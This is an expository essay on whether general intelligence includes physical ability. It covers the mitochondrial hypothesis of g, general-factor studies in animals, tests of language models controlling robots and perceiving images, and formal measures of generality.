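In 2018 the psychologist David Geary proposed that the most fundamental biological source of differences in g is how efficiently mitochondria work. Mitochondria are structures inside cells that produce most of the body's usable energy. In *Mitochondria as the Linchpin of General Intelligence*, Geary (2019) links them to reasoning through a series of levels. Mitochondria power nerve cells, nerve cells make up local brain systems, and networks of these systems support working memory and reasoning.

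In Geary's account, an inefficient energy supply limits performance at every level above it, whereas an injury to one of the higher systems need not affect the lower levels. A person is most likely to reach the energy limit during a long, unfamiliar problem that engages much of the brain, just as a weak heart is easier to notice during a stress test than on a stroll. Since mitochondria power the whole body, the hypothesis would also help explain why people with higher g tend to be healthier, and why someone whose reasoning declines sharply in old age usually loses speed too.

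Geary (2020), in *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, sets out three predictions:

- People with signs of healthier mitochondria should do better on mental tests, especially complex ones.
- As a disease damages someone's mitochondria, their thinking should decline in parallel.
- Treatments that improve mitochondria should improve thinking.

One critic asked whether intelligent people should then also be fast runners. Geary answers that they need not be, because natural selection can shape legs and brains separately even if both use the same kind of energy. He does expect legs and brains to decline together as a person's mitochondria deteriorate. So his hypothesis fits the finding that strong conscripts were no more intelligent than weak ones.

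### Tests of the hypothesis

Most tests of the first prediction have relied on indirect measures. Some researchers count copies of mitochondrial DNA in blood cells as a rough measure of how many working mitochondria a cell has. Geary cites a study of 1,067 people in which older participants with more copies had better cognitive scores. In two other studies of older people, the correlations between copy number and scores on particular tests were 0.33 and 0.46. But Geary acknowledges that blood cells may be a poor guide to brain cells.

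In *Mitochondrial complex I density is associated with IQ and cognition*, Shatalina, Whitehurst and colleagues (2024) injected 20 healthy adults with a radioactive tracer that attaches to complex I, a large enzyme in mitochondria, and scanned their brains. Among the 16 who took the Wechsler test, those with more of the enzyme in certain brain regions had higher IQs. Enzyme levels were not significantly linked to IQ estimated from a reading test, or to a composite of all the cognitive tests.

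They conclude that their findings support the theory. However, the composite is the closest the study comes to measuring g, so its failure to correlate counts against the theory. This is only weak evidence, because 16 people are too few to rule out even a moderate correlation. Larger samples may become easier to obtain, since *Individualised mapping of living human brain mitochondria by MRI* (2026) describes a way to estimate mitochondrial features from MRI scans.

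Tian and colleagues measured mitochondria in muscle instead. They had 506 people with an average age of 74 lie in a scanner and kick hard for about 30 seconds, which used up part of an energy reserve in the thigh. The scanner then recorded how fast the muscle restored it. People whose recovery rate was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.09 higher on a standardized cognitive scale, a small difference. In the whole sample, recovery rate did not predict how much people's thinking later declined, but among men, faster recovery went with slower decline on a test of executive function.

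On the second prediction, Geary concedes that nobody has yet run a well-designed study that follows people with mitochondrial disorders as their disease progresses. Existing studies suggest, as he would expect, that these patients have trouble with tasks that demand attention more often than with stored knowledge.

Trials of diet and exercise provide evidence for the third prediction. In a trial with nearly 1,200 older people at risk of dementia, a two-year programme that included diet, exercise and mental stimulation improved overall cognition by 0.13 standard deviations. The trial cannot show whether the improvement came from changes in mitochondria, other effects of diet and exercise, or the mental stimulation.

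Other psychologists doubt the hypothesis. In *Déjà vu All Over Again*, Matzel, Crawford and Sauce (2020) call it "generally implausible" and compare it to earlier attempts to find a single biological cause of intelligence. In *The Mitochondrial Theory of g Is Incompatible with Genetic Evidence*, Ujma and Kovacs (2020) object that if the hypothesis were true, genes that influence g should act through mitochondria, which does not fit current genetic evidence.

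Geary replies with a study of brain tissue from people who had taken cognitive tests for up to 20 years before they died. It found that 157 of the 579 proteins associated with how well people kept their cognitive abilities were mitochondrial. This is good evidence that mitochondria matter in ageing, but weaker evidence about why one healthy 25-year-old reasons better than another, which a theory of g also has to explain.

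### A common cause and a common ability

Even if Geary is right, metabolism would be a precondition of intelligence rather than a component. If some houses in a village have an unreliable electricity supply, their lamps dim and their radios fade, so the quality of the light correlates with the quality of the sound. The shared supply explains the correlation, but the lamp still isn't part of the radio. Likewise, efficient mitochondria could help a person both to reason and to heal quickly, but healing still wouldn't be a kind of reasoning.

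Geary describes energy as a ceiling on performance, which fits this reading. Raising the ceiling allows better performance but does not supply the knowledge or strategy a problem requires. The hypothesis is also about how efficiently cells use fuel, which is only one part of metabolic competence.

### What the tests for animals measure

Researchers have looked for g in animals by giving each one several learning tasks. In a common set of five, mice learn a maze, find a platform in water using landmarks, tell odours apart, link a signal with something unpleasant, and act to avoid a nuisance such as bright light. Burkart and colleagues report that the first factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the differences in performance among rodents. Mice that score high on it also tend to have better working memory and do better on simple tests of reasoning.

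Most of these tests were not designed to measure physical skill, although a mouse has to run or swim to complete them. The term "physical cognition" can also mislead, because in research on animals it usually means understanding objects, space and quantities, rather than understanding other animals. The "physical" part of a well-known test for apes, for example, includes remembering where food is and judging which amount is larger, which a chimpanzee can do well without being strong or agile.

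In 2006, Matzel and other researchers tested physical abilities separately from learning. They gave 43 mice the usual learning tasks and also measured how fast the mice ran and swam, how well they balanced and how hard they could grip. A g factor explained 32% of the differences in how the mice did on the learning tasks, but it did not correlate with sensory or motor function. This is one of the most direct tests of whether physical and reasoning abilities go together, and it suggests that they largely do not, at least in mice. With only 43 mice, though, a correlation below about 0.3 would not have been statistically significant.

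Results for other physical measures are less consistent. In a 2008 study of 56 young and old mice, some of the 12 non-cognitive measures correlated with g, and the old mice whose learning had declined were heavier and less active. Physical and mental abilities may therefore correlate more strongly in a sample that includes ageing animals, which would fit Geary's view.

A correlation of this kind does not show that increasing one trait will increase the other. Mice with higher g explore new places more, but when researchers gave mice extensive experience of 12 new environments, the mice explored more and their g did not increase. Training their working memory did increase their g.

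A study of 16 New Zealand robins included a motor task among its six tests. The first factor explained 34% of the differences in the birds' scores, and 45% after the researchers removed the motor task and the birds that preferred a particular colour. As in the invented table, a general factor can look stronger when movement is left out. But the researchers made two changes at once, and using fewer tests tends to raise the percentage anyway.

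Newer studies still disagree about how widespread g is. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reports that most bird species tested so far show a pattern like that of mice and humans, with song sparrows as an exception. In *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*, Aellen and colleagues (2021) report that they did not find this pattern in the fish they studied.

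### How strong the evidence for animal g is

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they see as "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals.

This may seem to conflict with the 30% to 40% in rodents, which is close to the human figure. But many animal studies use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that summarizes the scores in a slightly different way. If a researcher gives k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component explains

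(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the differences. With five completely unrelated tests, it would still explain 20%. With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, it would explain about 35%. A figure in the thirties therefore needs only weak correlations when there are few tests. With ten tests, explaining 40% would take an average correlation of about 0.33.

Positive correlations can also have a simpler explanation than general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) points out that several tasks may all depend on one narrower process, such as learning to associate a cue with a reward. Appetite could also explain the correlations, because a hungry animal may try harder at every task that rewards correct choices with food. The robin researchers checked for this by timing how long each bird took to hop onto a scale to eat a mealworm. They treated a metabolic state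 as a possible source of error in measuring cognition, not as part of what they wanted to measure.

Burkart and colleagues agree that researchers still need to show that the statistical factor in animals reflects general intelligence, especially in primates. *More Than One Cognition* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes the more basic objection that researchers wrongly assume animals' cognitive skills cluster as humans' do. If animals' skills cluster differently, tests modelled on human ones could miss what an animal's abilities have in common.

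### From individuals to species and machines

All these correlations were measured among individuals of one species, and correlations across species can differ. For example, large species of mammal tend to live longer than small ones, but large dogs tend to die younger than small dogs. Similarly, even if balance and learning are unrelated among mice, more physically skilled species might still have evolved better reasoning. Burkart and colleagues distinguish the two by writing g for differences between individuals and G for differences between species.

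Results from humans and animals are an even less certain guide to machines. Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI as a reflection of the shared variance in artificial system performances, the AI equivalent of g. Finding out whether physical skill contributes to it would require giving many AI systems the same tests of reasoning and robot control. The result would depend partly on business decisions. If companies trained only their best reasoning models to control robots, the two abilities would correlate even if neither helped the other.

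A weak correlation also doesn't determine what a definition should include. Knowledge of the rules of the road probably has little to do with good eyesight, but a licensing authority can reasonably require both because drivers need them. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do human work can likewise include manual skill because some of that work requires it. The weak correlation matters more to someone who wants a single score that predicts performance on unfamiliar problems.

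A strong correlation also doesn't show that two things belong together. Primary school pupils with bigger feet tend to read better, because they are older. A more informative test is to change one ability and see whether the other changes too. Illness provided such a test in Hawking's case, since he lost movement but could still reason.

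## What AI models' perception and robot control show

Language models allow the reverse of the test Hawking's illness provided, because they learn to reason without a body and researchers can then connect them to one. If strength in language and reasoning carries over to seeing and moving, the models that reason best should also control robots best, even without special training.

### Four ways to control a robot

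Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, ran one of the most detailed tests of this kind for Anthropic in July. They connected 12 general-purpose language models from five companies to several bodies:

- simulated toys, including a pendulum to balance upright and a pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, which was new to every model
- a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, the Unitree Go2, and a real one in an office
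- a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the Unitree G1
- a simulated arm with seven joints, fixed in place in a kitchen.

A control interface is the level at which a model commands a robot. The researchers used four:

- In direct control, the model chooses each small movement or motor force itself.
- In programmatic control, it writes a program that reads the sensors and issues the commands.
- In policy control, it gives instructions to a policy, a separate neural network that already knows how to turn them into coordinated movements.
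- In reinforcement learning supervision, it trains a new policy by trial and error and then puts that policy in charge of the robot.

Controlling a legged robot directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator for the toys and the legged robots while a model generated its next command. They did not pause it for the arm, which stays stable between commands.

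Pausing shows whether a model can find the right movement, but not whether it could do so in time. For some skills, timing is most of the difficulty. A falcon diving at 300 kilometres an hour travels about 250 metres in three seconds, so if it corrected its course only every three seconds, it would rarely catch a pigeon. But part of a model's delay is unrelated to how well it thinks. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes such delays partly to limited internet speeds.

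### What the models could do

Berman and colleagues averaged most of their results into a composite score, which more than tripled from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the study. The average also includes measures such as how long a robot kept its balance, so a score of 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

Models that had to control the arm's joints directly completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Mythos Preview again did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models tended to get further before failing, and more of them reached and grasped the right object.

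No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether it commanded the motors, wrote a program or trained a policy. The four-legged robot was easier, and several models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

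The same models did much better when a ready-made policy handled the movements. With a ready-made walking policy, they could steer the four-legged robot through simple courses, but they failed at tasks that required them to keep track of their position for long. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's robotics score depends as much on the body and the interface as on the model.

In another test, the language models worked with MolmoAct, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every language model did much better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

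The researchers then chose three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself. Several language models improved on its performance, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the tasks. Good reasoning therefore helped little with movements that a specialized model had already learned, but it could sometimes help in unfamiliar situations where that model failed alone. This is roughly what one would expect general intelligence to contribute.

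### Failures to see

Some of the models' failures to control robots were due to poor perception. When the researchers told a model which way the four-legged robot was facing, in degrees, the model navigated better in every configuration they tried. For the arm, they added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% with the same arm and motors.

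Tests with the real robot in the office produced similar errors. One model detected its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and steered the robot towards the glass. Another recognised a bin but wrongly classed it as out of the way and walked the robot into it. No model completed a full loop of the office hallway by vision alone.

Models also make visual mistakes when they aren't controlling a robot. Kelly and other researchers at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

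People working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions the exam is based on, usually in about a minute each. The researchers had removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved, which raised the score from 80.3%. The best models are therefore no worse than a typical person at easy questions, though the exam does not measure how consistently one person would answer over repeated tries.

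The 73% figure depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, so it doesn't prove that models see less well than they reason. If three quarters of an exam's questions used pictures, about three quarters of the errors would be visual even for a system equally good at both kinds of question. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text, which is better evidence that the two abilities differ.

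Tests with scientific images support the same conclusion. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the best model scored 64%, and models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher. However, the questions also require scientific knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it misunderstands an image rather than because it fails to see what is in it.

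### A humanoid in a kitchen and another in a factory

In July, none of the models could get a G1 humanoid to stand up, but by November models were doing much better with the same type of robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated G1, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

The models attempted ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and walking, which every other model also did perfectly. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. No model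 ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

The models controlled the humanoid by writing and running code, so the interface most resembles programmatic control in Anthropic's study. But that code might set the angle of every joint, or it might just tell a ready-made controller to walk forward. Some of the improvement since July is surely real progress. Still, even the weaker models walked perfectly, which suggests that they had help with balance, and walking from an upright start is a different task from getting up off the floor.

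Google DeepMind used another kind of interface for a factory test that it announced the same month. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes its system as a vision-language-action model, like MolmoAct. The new system ran on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, and succeeded 96% of the time.

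*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that two models achieved this together. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive said a few weeks of further training had markedly improved the model, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026).

Google did not disclose how many attempts the 96% was based on. It could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. With only 25 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 80%.

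| Test | Body | What the tested model did | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | Simulated arm | Chose each movement of the hand | 5.5% of attempts |
| Standing up | Simulated humanoid | Commanded the motors, wrote a program or trained a policy | No successes |
| Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid | Wrote and ran code after five practice episodes per task | 61 of 100 episodes |
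| Sorting car parts | Real humanoid | Controlled the arms and hands while a second model tracked the job | 96%, number of attempts undisclosed |

The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests were too different. The factory robot did one job after weeks of training, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra attempted ten tasks after brief practice at each. By Chollet's standard, under which learning a skill from little experience counts for more, 61% on the second test could be better evidence of intelligence than 96% on the first. How much of each result can be credited to the model depends on whether a trained controller counts as part of the tested system.

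Measuring the effect of an interface requires holding the model, the body and the tasks constant. Berman and colleagues did this when they compared direct control of the arm with supervision of MolmoAct. The information that passes through an interface can also affect performance. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article about a simulated robot competition, reports that when testers stopped telling a model how far its movements had missed their targets, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and its average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. In a separate test with blocks, a model without a record of its earlier actions succeeded in two layouts instead of four, because it kept repeating the same failed attempt.

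### One general ability or several

These results could mean that models have one general ability that is slowly extending to the control of robot bodies, or that they have separate abilities that engineers have joined together.

How models learn from failure is evidence for a general ability. In Anthropic's tests with simulated toys, newer Claude models were usually little better than older ones at the first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts. The ability to notice a mistake and change strategy is useful in almost any subject, and here it carried over to movement. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had produced an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. However, a single demonstration by the model's own maker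 is weak evidence, since we don't know how many less impressive ones there were.

The evidence for separate abilities is that giving a model more time to reason made little difference in most of Anthropic's tests. Exceptions included Mythos Preview, whose navigation score ranged from about 40 to 54 out of 100 depending on how much it reasoned. In the robot competition, general-purpose models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a policy called Paimon at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

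Engineers also often teach manipulation separately. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges for humanoids, told Scientific American that a person typically guides a robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. A robot trained this way can learn to spread peanut butter without improving at mathematics.

Rodney Brooks goes further and denies that language has anything to do with the hard problems of robotics. The forum thread *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* reproduces the Samuel Greengard article that contains his remark. A result from the robot competition suggests that Brooks overstates the case. A model recognised a pot but failed to work out the right grip and held it awkwardly. When the testers added a written hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands.

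Needing practice does not rule out a general ability, just as someone who has read a book about tennis can be generally intelligent and still have to practise. How much practice a system needs and how far the result transfers are more important. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to plan a whole route for the four-legged robot from a map, without a camera. On an easy L-shaped course, Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a harder course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial even after 20 practice runs. So far, learning from failure and supervising a policy have carried over to robot control better than precise control and long-range planning have.

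### Robot scores and general scores

If models have one general ability, those that do well on general tests should also control robots well. Some of the best data on this come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models. Playground compared 21 language models and found a strong rank correlation (0.81) between their scores on 13 coding tests and their ratings for robot control, which means the two measures put the models in much the same order.

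Part of the link comes from the test method, because language models in these tests usually control a robot by writing code. A model that writes better programs tends to get a better robot score even if it is no better at judging distances or forces. The block design test for people has a similar problem, because its score is meant to measure mental ability but partly reflects skill with the hands.

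Another possible explanation is that many scores rise together over time as developers release models with more computing power and better training data. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. The improvement might have come from better reasoning, better vision, special training with robots or all three.

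Coding scores and robot ratings could be strongly correlated just because both improved over time, even if getting better at coding did nothing for robot control. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with release date, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between them would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the figure Playground found, though the real correlations with release date may be lower. Their shared improvement therefore cannot show whether they reflect one ability or two.

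Departures from the trend are more informative because they show that coding and robot control can improve at very different rates. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

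GPT-6.2 Astra is also far better with robots than its general scores predict. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general questions but includes no robot test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. When Playground controlled for both this index and coding, GPT-6.2 Astra still rated 362 points above the trend. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test, so 362 points means about eight times.

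Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that no one can yet identify the cause of the recent jump from public results. If Playground is right, much of the jump comes from specialised training, which supports the view that the abilities are separate. But GPT-6.2 Astra might instead have improved at a fairly general ability that these indexes barely measure, such as imagining objects in three dimensions, which would help with both engineering drawings and laundry.

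A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training some identical copies of a model on robot control and others on mathematics for the same length of time, then testing all of them on both. If training in either skill also improved the other, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If training improved only the skill being trained, the two abilities would look separate, at least in models built like that one.

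## How each definition changes a measurement of generality

Researchers' choices about which scores to count and how to combine them can reverse a ranking of systems by generality, even if they knew exactly how well every system reasons, moves and stays alive.

### A language model and a dog

Suppose a language model and a dog take tests of five abilities. A typical person scores 100, the maximum, on each test. The scores are invented.

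| Ability | Language model | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 95 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 15 |
| Perception | 70 | 100 |
| Movement | 10 | 100 |
| Self-maintenance | 0 | 100 |

Hendrycks and colleagues count roughly the first three abilities. Burnell and colleagues add movement, and someone who agreed with Bruiger that intelligence is the ability to survive would add self-maintenance.

| Abilities counted | Model's mean | Dog's mean | Model's lowest score | Dog's lowest score |
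|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, reasoning and perception | 86.7 | 39 | 70 | 2 |
| The same plus movement | 67.5 | 54.3 | 10 | 2 |
| All five | 54 | 63.4 | 0 | 2 |

When generality is measured by the mean score, the model ranks well above the dog until the definition includes self-maintenance, at which point the dog ranks higher. When it is measured by the lowest score, the dog ranks higher only if the definition includes all five abilities. The dog's lowest score is then 2 and the model's is 0, which is weak evidence that the dog is a generalist.

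A typical person scores 100 in every row because the tests use people as the standard. If the tests used dogs as the standard instead, people might look narrow, since their poor sense of smell would lower their perception score.

The number of categories matters as much as what they include, because regrouping the same five abilities can change whether the dog or the model has the higher mean. If we merge language and reasoning into one category, the dog's lead grows to 77.1 against 43.8. If we instead split language into reading, writing, speaking and listening, and give each the old language score, the model leads by 69.4 to 40.4.

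Splitting a category affects the lowest score only if its parts have different scores. The dog's 2 for language might be the average of 4 for understanding words and 0 for speaking. If these were separate categories, the dog's lowest score would fall to 0 and the dog would tie with the model.

Real frameworks also weight movement differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give moving a pointer 1% of the total. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including generation. If the faculties counted equally, and motor control were one of five equal tests of generation, motor control would be worth 2%. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, a Chinese test based on stages of child development, has six dimensions: vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. With equal weights, motion would be worth about 17%.

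Without the limit of 100, a dog might score 1,000 for perception because of its nose, which would raise its mean for language, reasoning and perception to 339. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by scoring a system on the percentage of people it outperforms, which cannot exceed 100. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover abilities that AI systems already have and people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

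### Measuring generality separately from ability

A mean score doesn't distinguish a system that does every task fairly well from one that does half of them very well and the rest badly. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that does. It counts an agent as fully general if the agent can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. An assistant that could do every simple task but no harder ones would be general without being very capable.

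The calculation starts by giving every task a difficulty, h. For each difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at which the agent succeeds. The agent's capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M, is larger when more of the successes are on difficult tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

These give the spread, S, and generality, Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 ÷ S

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M is exactly Ψ² ÷ 2. Its spread is then zero and its generality is infinite. Since infinity is an awkward score, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. Here are three agents with the same capability, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

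| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

This measure applies to a single individual, unlike the g factor, which describes a group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the differences in their results, but some individuals were very general. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero because they failed more often on easy mazes than on hard ones.

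The researchers also compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones that followed a different kind of rule.

In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were more general than macaques and six types of neural network. People and macaques were consistently good at the easiest pictures, but none of the networks were. Overall, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that humans tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, though simple learning programs were more general than people on one set of tasks.

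The result for rats shows that a generality score depends heavily on how difficulty is measured. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, and the researchers measured difficulty by the number of smells to remember, up to about 70. Most of the rats had a generality near zero, because they were almost as likely to fail with a few smells as with many. The number of smells may be a poor measure of what a rat finds difficult, so a low score doesn't necessarily make a rat a specialist.

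This becomes a serious problem when the tasks include physical ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow researchers to derive difficulty from other agents' results, so a task counts as easy if most of them can do it. Suppose a language model can summarise a page and prove a theorem but cannot walk across a room or fold a shirt. Most people find walking easiest, then folding, summarising and proving. If we rank the tasks in that order, with equal steps in difficulty, the model succeeds only at the two hardest, and its normalised generality is −1. If we use the success rates of other language models instead, summarising and proving are the easiest tasks, and its normalised generality is 1.

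Rating tasks by how hard people find them assumes that a general system should be able to do what people find easy, including walking. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to replace a human worker, but it needs a separate justification if the aim is to measure generality in any agent. A measure of difficulty based on the tasks themselves might avoid it, but researchers have not agreed on one that covers both walking and proving theorems.

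### What belongs to the system

Anyone using these measures also has to decide where the tested system ends. Suppose engineers connect the language model in the first example to a robot with a trained walking controller, and its movement score rises from 10 to 80. Its mean for all five abilities then rises from 54 to 68, which is higher than the dog's. This increase counts as a gain in generality only if the controller is part of the tested system.

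Burnell and colleagues, who would include built-in tools, point out that the brain also consists of specialised parts that work together. The comparison is fair because nobody subtracts the contribution of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, from a person's score. But a person always has the same cerebellum, whereas one language model can run with many controllers or none, so a score for a model and its controller together doesn't predict what the model will do in a different robot.

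The boundary problem arises with bodies, as in Anthropic's robot experiments, where models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but it also arises with software. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzle test, requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for itself. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further setup in which Astra could write and run its own code.

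The AGI Society's comparison also includes an example from mathematics. OpenAI reported that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it alone.

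Applying one rule to both animals and machines is difficult. If we excluded every part the agent didn't produce, the robot would lose its controller, but the cow would also lose the microbes that digest its grass. If we included everything that normally keeps the agent going, a pet dog would get credit for the food its owner buys. A language model would get credit for the repairs technicians make to its servers, and its score for self-maintenance might rise from 0 to nearly 100.

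Testing the parts both separately and together is the most informative approach. When Berman and colleagues did this with a robot arm, the trained controller performed familiar tasks better by itself than when a language model supervised it. Someone who saw only the joint score might have credited the language model with skill at these tasks, even though it was lowering the controller's performance.

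### Animals and machines in the same tests

The dog's scores had to be invented partly because few tests suit both dogs and language models. Researchers have tried to create such tests by adapting laboratory experiments with animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated laboratory, first released in 2019, with several thousand experiments based on common designs in animal behaviour research.

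In Animal-AI, a ball-shaped agent moves around a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. The agent earns a reward for touching a green or yellow sphere, and loses points for touching a red one and as time passes. The main set of 900 tasks has ten levels. At the easier levels, the agent fetches food or goes around a wall. At harder ones, it has to remember where an object went out of sight or use a tool to get a reward.

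More than 60 entrants competed in the first Animal-AI competition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best systems did significantly worse than a child, except at food retrieval, numerosity and internal modelling (keeping track of surroundings the agent cannot currently see).

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues later gave 40 of the tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models saw pictures of the arena and replied with short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. They completed some of the tasks but did worse than 59 children aged six to ten who had attempted the same 40. These models are now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

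The ball cannot fall over and has no limbs to coordinate, so most Animal-AI tasks measure understanding of objects and space rather than physical competence. A model that did well might still be unable to walk. Using such a simple body makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it leaves out much of what the dog is good at.

AI results on animal tests have changed quickly. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* found that leading models at the time scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition, and concluded that spatial cognition had not yet emerged in them. By April 2026, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) had found that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on nine tests adapted from research on rats and mice. Random moves succeeded in 38% of trials, and Bugaud estimated that rodents would succeed in about 78.9%.

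The models saw each apparatus as a drawing made of typed characters. Their instructions explained how to move but not the goal of each test, which they had to discover from rewards. In the radial arm maze, the agent must collect four rewards from eight arms without revisiting an arm. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents and 10% for the best model that anyone can download and run.

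However, no rodent took these versions of the tests. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published experiments that used other procedures and measures of success. In the original Morris water maze, a mouse swims until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and then has to remember where the platform is. The typed version involves no swimming and marks the platform with its own symbol on the map, so a simple route-finding program can succeed every time. Claude's score therefore doesn't show that it has a better spatial memory than a mouse.

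Scores also depend on the interface. The success rate of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it had to choose at once. Bugaud concludes that the scores measure a model together with its interface, not the model alone.

### Different senses and motives

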